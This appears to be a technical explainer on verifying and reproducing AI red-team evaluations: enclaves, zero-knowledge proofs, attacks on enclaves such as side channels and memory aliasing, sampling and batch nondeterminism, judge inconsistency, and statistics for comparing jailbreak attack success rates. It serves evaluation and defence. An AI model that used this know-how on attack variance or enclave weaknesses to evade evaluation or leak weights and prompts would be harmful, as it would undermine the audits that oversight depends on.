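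Evaluators sometimes need a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer, as well as its text. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, measured the overhead of recording activations in an enclave with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, along with times for a second, unnamed model. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the test.

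| Way of running the model | Second model, no enclave | Second model, enclave | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| With activation recording | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The GPU computes at almost full speed in an enclave, but all traffic between it and the CPU has to be encrypted. Normally there is little traffic, because the software records the hundreds of instructions needed for a token and replays them with a single command. The tool that copies out activations does not work during a replay, so the software has to send every instruction separately and encrypt each one. The second row shows that this accounts for nearly all of the increase.

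Switching off the replay adds a lot of time even without an enclave. For the second model, recording activations raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, a factor of 3.5, and the enclave then added 38% to that. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the replay only for the layers under study, which would reduce both delays.

Current enclaves are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many machines into one protected cluster.

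### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data in it. The verifier relies on mathematics rather than a trusted chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to tests of AI models. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

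Their software first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only if each step of the computation is correct. From the circuit it generates a proving key and a verification key. The developer runs the model on a test item x in the usual way and gets the output f(x). The software then uses the proving key and the secret weights W to produce a proof π. The developer publishes:

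(x, f(x), π, H(W))

Anyone with the verification key can confirm that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) outputs f(x) for input x. If H(W) is the same in every proof, one model produced all the answers. The developer can publish the proofs together, or add another circuit that combines them and reveals only the final score.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one was extremely slow in 2024:

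| Model | Parameters | Equations in the circuit | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

nanoGPT has fewer parameters than the image generator but uses each of them in more operations, which is why its proof takes longer. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates. At 2,781 seconds each, the proofs for a run of 100,000 tokens would take almost nine years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as this version of nanoGPT.

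South and colleagues propose ways to avoid proving everything at once. The developer can answer immediately and deliver the proof later, or prove only the answers that somebody challenges. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of its answers, 59 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Proving has become faster since then. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how his group and others have narrowed the gap over the past two years. By that account, real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. The 2024 figures therefore shouldn't be taken as current, but the account gives no newer speeds. Enclaves remain the method that people have used on a commercial model.

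Proofs that required less computation would not by themselves solve the mutual privacy problem, because whoever produces the proof has to run a computation on both the prompts and the weights. In South and colleagues' design, the developer produces the proof and therefore sees the corpus. The proof can hide the prompts from the public by revealing only their hash, but an evaluator who wants to hide them from the developer also needs an enclave or some other technique.

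### Broken chips and physical attacks

An enclave moves trust from the developer and the evaluator to the chip maker. If the secrets in its chips leaked, or if it misused the keys it uses to certify them, someone could sign a report for a run that never took place. In the Cambridge prototype, the hardware vendor was AWS, which also owned the machines.

Schnabl and colleagues reply that the parties can run the test on several vendors' hardware and let each reader choose which signature to believe. They acknowledge that this weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the corpus. If two platforms each have an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that both signatures are worthless is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one platform leaks is 9.75%.

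Trask and colleagues argue that the trust placed in the chip maker is limited. The closed firmware inside the processor is the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot give one evaluator a special version. The firmware's version number also affects the key that signs the report, so a verifier can reject versions with known faults.

Attackers can sometimes get past an enclave's protection without the chip maker's keys. Researchers have used side-channel attacks to infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, and have disrupted enclaves with malicious interrupts. In 2025 they also demonstrated memory aliasing, which bypasses the protection by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Schnabl and colleagues cite these attacks and respond that verifiers can stop accepting a vulnerable version, since every report identifies the software that the enclave started from.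 Revocation protects later runs, but it can't recover weights or prompts that have already leaked, and it leaves readers unsure about results signed before anyone knew of the fault.

Physical access makes attacks easier, and in a double-blind test the party with physical access may also have a motive to attack. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Against a state that controls its own data centre, it considers signatures from chips inside the building insufficient on their own and suggests adding outside measurements, such as power consumption. These coarse measurements could help to show what kind of work the chips were doing, but they would not identify 400 particular prompts.

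### A poor test with a valid proof

An enclave would sign the result of the absurd "hibiscus" test just as it would sign the result of a good test. South and colleagues say that an attestation produced by their own method is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Secrecy makes flaws in the corpus harder to notice, because outsiders see only a hash and a rate and can't point out that all 400 prompts are in English or that half are copies of one jailbreak. The Cambridge protocol deals with this by having the regulator approve the code and corpus beforehand, so the public relies on the regulator to judge the test and on the enclave to run it.

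South and colleagues suggest that the corpus owner could also publish separate zero-knowledge proofs of facts about the dataset, tied to the same hash. The number of prompts in each language would be easy to express as a computation. Somebody still has to read the prompts to judge whether they resemble the attacks a product will face, because that is hard to express as a computation.

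## Repeating a red-team run and comparing the results

An outsider who wants to check the invented run's rate of 12.0% can reuse almost everything from that run or almost nothing. There are four kinds of repetition:

| Kind | What the evaluator reuses | Controls needed | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Saved verdicts | A protected verdict file, the number of attempts and the rule for missing verdicts | The published rate follows from the verdicts |
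| Rescoring | Saved prompts and responses | A protected transcript, and the same scorer with the same threshold | The verdicts follow from the responses |
| Requerying | Corpus, scanner, scorer, harness and settings | A complete run manifest and a way to identify the target | The target still has about the same rate on these prompts |
| Retesting | Only the claim | A precise statement of the claim, and a manifest for the new instrument | The finding does not depend on one set of prompts or one scorer |

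Recomputing the result from the saved verdicts takes little effort, so it makes sense to start there. If an outsider gets 15.0% instead of the published figure, somebody has made an arithmetic error or left out some attempts, and querying the target again would not help find the mistake. A retest that gives 20% is much harder to interpret, because the prompts and the scorer have both changed and the target may have changed too.

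### Checking saved evidence

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a procedure that combines several of these checks. The software tests privacy attacks on language models that a client and a server run jointly. The client keeps the text and sends the server only intermediate numbers, from which the attacker tries to reconstruct the text. The procedure first compares the saved files with their hashes, then rescores the attacker's saved reconstructions, and finally generates new reconstructions from pinned inputs. The hashes are unsigned, so they don't protect against a dishonest producer.

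The software also saves the messages between client and server, so researchers can run a new attack on the same messages as an earlier one. Politis and Pappas used saved inputs to compare their version of a published attack, BiSR, with the original program. All 3,072 pairs of reconstructions were identical. In the main setting, their version recovered 93.21% of tokens, while another attack in the suite recovered 97.38%.

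Testing an attack on different kinds of text resembles a retest. A simpler attack recovered 63.25% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages, 64.94% in program code and 100% in clinical notes written from templates. A claim that it recovers about two-thirds of a text would hold up in a retest on code but not on the notes.

A check can appear to rescore a run while reusing the old verdict. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, report this fault in their own software, which tests agents on tasks that change midway, such as one where a clinic session moves after the agent has read its location. Another AI model built 28 test cases from archived runs, 10 intact and 18 corrupted. The program that replays the original evaluation accepted all the intact cases but rejected none of the corrupted ones. It rebuilt some evidence from the raw logs but kept the archived conclusions about whether the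 run was valid and the task complete, so its verdict always matched the old one.

A separately written scorer gave the expected answer in all 28 cases, but it judged only the task's outcome. Another program, which checked whether each run was valid, rejected 14 of the 18 corrupted cases. The combined checks did worse on cases from a Gemini agent that had seen the rules and some archived runs but not the code. They counted 12 of 39 corrupted cases as clean and rejected 3 of 16 intact ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers in that set, so the error rates are uncertain. An evaluator who reports that rescoring agreed with the original should state which values the second program calculated and which it copied.

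### Sampling

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it draws one at random. Because of this random draw, the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the verdict changes. The study sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It used four temperatures and five random seeds, which gave 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label was not the same in all five runs at one temperature:

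| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The study's headline figure is higher, at 18–28% of prompts depending on the model, because it includes changes across all 20 settings. A run manifest would list a different temperature as a changed setting, so the table better shows how much results vary between runs with matching manifests.

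Some kinds of request were much less stable than others. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses have the same label. By that definition, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A corpus with many borderline requests will therefore give less repeatable results, even with the same target.

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the label derived from multiple samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This advice works for finding out how a model usually responds, but is less well suited to finding rare failures. If a prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a harmful answer, three samples will miss it about 86% of the time.

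### Server load and deterministic inference

Labels changed even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. Larsen attributes this to inconsistency in the judge and to numerical differences on the GPU. The numerical differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and all the following text depends on that choice.

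Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users do not control which other requests share theirs. It adds that a fixed seed does not prevent this variation, because it controls only the random draws.

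*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, are highly sensitive to the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs sharing the model. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver and library versions to the list. Evaluators can record all of these factors if they run the target themselves, but they cannot record the load on a provider's server.

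In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a remedy called batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these kernels, the model Qwen3-8B gave exactly the same output in 1,000 runs, at a performance overhead of about 61.5%. LLM-42 generates text in the usual fast way, then verifies it and redoes any part that fails. Its overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatable output. Other researchers propose calculating with 32-bit numbers, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studies whether training can make a model less prone to switching tokens when the batch changes.

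A change in the text often leaves the safety verdict the same. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often the verdict itself changes. Across 31,410 scored responses from three small models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety verdicts and 0.14% of verdicts on ability tests. A reviewer read 63 of the cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were errors by the automatic scorer, such as misjudging a reworded refusal. The corrected estimate is about 0.16%, or less than one verdict in a run of 400.

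This is far below the 5–12% in Larsen's study at temperature 0, partly because the two studies count differently. Larsen uses three labels, counts a prompt if any of its five responses has a different label, and includes the judge's inconsistency. Kadadekar counts changes in individual comparisons and, in the lower figure, removes scoring errors.

The rate also varies by model, from 0% to 2.39% across the 15 models in a larger study by Kadadekar. At the highest rate, about 10 of 400 verdicts would change even if the target and the instrument stayed the same. Models whose text changed more often also had more changed verdicts, with a correlation of 0.91. An evaluator can therefore identify fragile targets by sending the same prompts under different batch conditions and counting the changed outputs.

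Kadadekar then repeated 55 cases whose verdict had changed before. With standard software, 22 changed again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. This supports batching as the cause, but the test covered only three models of at most about 3 billion parameters on one type of GPU. The changes are also hard to repeat, since the other 33 cases did not change again with standard software.

### Hosted models, attackers and judges

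The EnvOS manifest hashes files from 29 locations in the project, but for a hosted model it covers only the name that the evaluator requested, so it would not reveal an unannounced update. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs obtained with supposedly deterministic settings to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Since outputs can differ under those settings anyway, the evaluator has to know how much an unchanged model varies. For the most fragile model in Kadadekar's study, ten changed verdicts would not be evidence that the provider had changed the model.

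An evaluator comparing two versions of a prompt or tool can reduce the effect of a silent model update by alternating between the versions, so that the update is likely to affect both. Kadu and colleagues balanced the order of their test conditions. Running a pinned model file locally, as Fisa does with Caleta, prevents silent updates, but results can still differ between machines.

Results also vary when the attacker adapts to the target. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as a process with three inputs: the system on which the attacker develops its attacks, the prompts it starts from, and the judge that guides it. Changing any of them can produce different attacks, even if the final scorer stays the same.

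Replaying saved attacks removes this variation, but it also changes what the run measures. In the paper's terms, an attack is direct if the attacker developed it on the system under test, and a transfer attack if the attacker developed it on another system. Attacks developed against a model in March therefore become transfer attacks when an evaluator runs them against an updated model in June. If the attack success rate falls, the updated model may be safer, or it may still be vulnerable to the same attacks with different wording.

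When Politis and Pappas tested different attackers against the same set of GPT-2 models and 256 documents, the share of documents reconstructed without errors ranged from 1.70% to 58.55%, depending on the attacker. These attackers differed in what they could see and what they knew, so two runs of the same attacker should differ much less. To measure that difference, an evaluator has to repeat the whole attack, as Politis and Pappas did with two random seeds on ten separately trained models.

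A judge model can label the same response differently from another judge, or differently when it is run again. In Larsen's study, two judges with the same instructions agreed on 89.1% of labels, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts had labels that varied across the 20 settings when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, compared with 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. At temperature 0, labels varied for 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts, and for at least 9 of them the only cause was the judge's inconsistency.

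### When attack success rates are comparable

Two rates may not be comparable even if both runs have complete manifests. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared. Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates the quantity it stands for.

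Attack success rates often can't be compared because evaluators made different numbers of attempts per prompt. Suppose 20 prompts in the invented corpus always succeed, 56 succeed half the time and the other 324 never do. One attempt per prompt gives 48 successes on average, or 12.0%. If the evaluator makes ten attempts per prompt and counts a prompt as successful when any of them works, the rate is 19.0%. If every prompt instead had a 12% chance of success on each attempt, the single-attempt rate would still be 12.0%, but the ten-attempt rate would be 72%. Converting between the two kinds of rate therefore requires results for each prompt.

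Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, the average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but success probabilities varied much more from prompt to prompt. The average therefore did not reflect a large change in how successful repeated attempts could be.

An unchanged judge can also distort a comparison between targets. In the invented run, the judge found 36 of 60 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12 other responses, giving a rate of 48/400, or 12.0%. Suppose a second target also gives 60 harmful answers, but in plainer language, so the same judge finds 48 of them and again wrongly flags 12 other responses. The second target's rate is then 60/400, or 15.0%, so it appears less safe than the first, although both gave the same number of harmful answers. Evaluators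 should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each target.

### The altered corpus in the statistics

The first invented run had 48 successes in 400 attempts. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of prompts. For p = 0.12 and n = 400, the interval is 8.8% to 15.2%. In the later run, after somebody had reworded ten of the successful prompts, there were 38 successes, or 9.5%. An analyst who treats the two totals as independent samples would calculate:

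z = (0.120 − 0.095) / √(2 × 0.1075 × 0.8925 / 400) ≈ 1.1

The value 0.1075 is the success rate of the two runs combined. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 25% of the time, so the drop looks like noise.

Because the two runs use the same 400 identifiers, the analyst can get a more sensitive test by comparing them item by item. If no other verdict changed, ten items went from success to failure and none went the other way. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely:

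p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

The analyst would now probably conclude that the model had become safer. The more sensitive test correctly detects a change, which makes this wrong explanation more convincing. Checking the corpus against its list of hashes reveals the cause, because the check fails for the same ten items. The two sets of verdicts alone do not reveal it.

An earlier EnvOS experiment had the same 10 to 0 split and the same p-value. An agent failed all ten booking tasks without an extra display at the review step and passed all ten with it. Kadu and colleagues had deliberately changed the display and kept the underlying tasks the same, so they had reason to attribute the difference to the display. They warn that their tests use one attempt per task in each condition, so the p-values do not account for variation between repeated attempts.

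A real comparison would have more noise than this invented one. The target runs at temperature 0.7. In Larsen's study, 11–20% of prompts changed label across five runs at that temperature, so some of the other 390 verdicts would probably change too. If sampling changes 12 more verdicts in each direction, the total is again 38, but 22 items have gone from success to failure and 12 the other way. The sign test then gives a p-value of about 0.12 and can't distinguish the tampering from sampling noise, but the hashes of the ten reworded prompts still don't match.

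### How much repeated attempts help

The interval of 8.8% to 15.2% is for the success rate in a larger population of prompts, assuming the 400 are a random sample from it. Repeats with the same 400 prompts should usually vary less than this. If 20 prompts always succeed and 56 succeed half the time, the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(56 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.7. About 95% of repeats would then give a rate between 10.2% and 13.8%.

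Making ten attempts at each prompt produces 4,000 verdicts. A formula that treats them all as independent gives an interval of 11.0% to 13.0%, which is far too narrow because there are still only 400 prompts. An interval that accounts for this runs from 9.3% to 14.7%, only slightly narrower than the interval from one attempt per prompt. The evaluator needs more prompts to get a much narrower interval.

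Evaluators can avoid the error by resampling whole prompts, with all their attempts, when they calculate the interval. Politis and Pappas resample documents and trained models this way. They tested their code by increasing the number of identical columns of data from 2 to 500. The interval correctly stayed the same, because the copies contained no new information.

### Exact repetition and attribution

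Reproducibility depends only partly on hashes, pinned versions and protected records. Recomputing results from saved files and rescoring with fixed code both rely heavily on these controls, because they should give exactly the same answer each time. But the controls cannot make a random process repeat itself, and Larsen's labels changed even with the same models and prompts.

The controls help to find the cause when a result changes. If the manifests match but the rate falls by more than it usually varies between repeats, the evaluator can rule out the hashed components and look at the target, the server and anything the manifest leaves out. Without the manifests, a changed prompt or scorer would be an equally plausible explanation.

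A finding can also recur without any of these controls. If a second team finds the same weakness with its own prompts and scorer, that is stronger evidence than a repeat with identical hashes, which could reproduce the same scoring error. But if the second team does not find it, both teams need records of their instruments to work out why.

Deterministic inference comes closest to making a run repeat exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproducibility of large models a tractable engineering problem, while *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against relying on deterministic inference. The objection is a good one for attack success rates, because a thousand identical outputs contain no more information about the model's behaviour than one. With deterministic inference, a prompt that normally succeeds in one attempt out of five could appear to work every time or never.

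Exact repetition helps find faults in the instrument. If repeated runs match character for character until somebody updates the scanner, the update almost certainly caused the difference, and the evaluator does not need a significance test. To measure the rate itself, the evaluator should use the product's normal settings. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the deployed service's batch setting.

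### What to report when comparing runs

A report that compares two runs should include:

1. the kind of repetition and the saved material it reused
2. every manifest entry that changed, and the components that neither manifest hashes
3. the number of prompts, attempts per prompt and runs, with the rate and the number of missing verdicts for each run
4. an interval based on resampling prompts, and whether it refers to these prompts or a larger population
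5. the number of verdicts that changed in each direction on the prompts that both runs share
6. the number of comparisons the evaluator made

The direction of changed verdicts can matter even when the overall rate barely changes. Kadadekar varied the other requests in the batch and detected no overall effect, although the test could only detect differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 verdicts that changed, 28 became less safe.

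The more comparisons one makes, the more likely it is that some will look significant by chance. In an insurance task in EnvOS, showing the current policy again raised Claude Sonnet 5's successes from 1 to 9 out of 10, with a p-value of 0.008. When Kadu and colleagues adjusted for 12 tests, the p-value rose to 0.078.

The evaluator should attribute a difference between results to the target only if the instrument stayed the same and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged target. If a component of the instrument changed, the evaluator should run the old and new versions against the same target, alternating between them.

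The report on the invented runs would state that the evaluator queried the target again with the same scanner, scorer and settings, but that the wording of ten prompts had changed. It would give overall success rates of 12.0% and 9.5%. For the 390 shared prompts, it would give 38 successes in each run and no changed verdicts. Finding no changes among 390 prompts is consistent with a true change rate of up to about 0.8%. To find out whether the target still fails on the ten original prompts, the evaluator would have to restore them from the backup and send them again.
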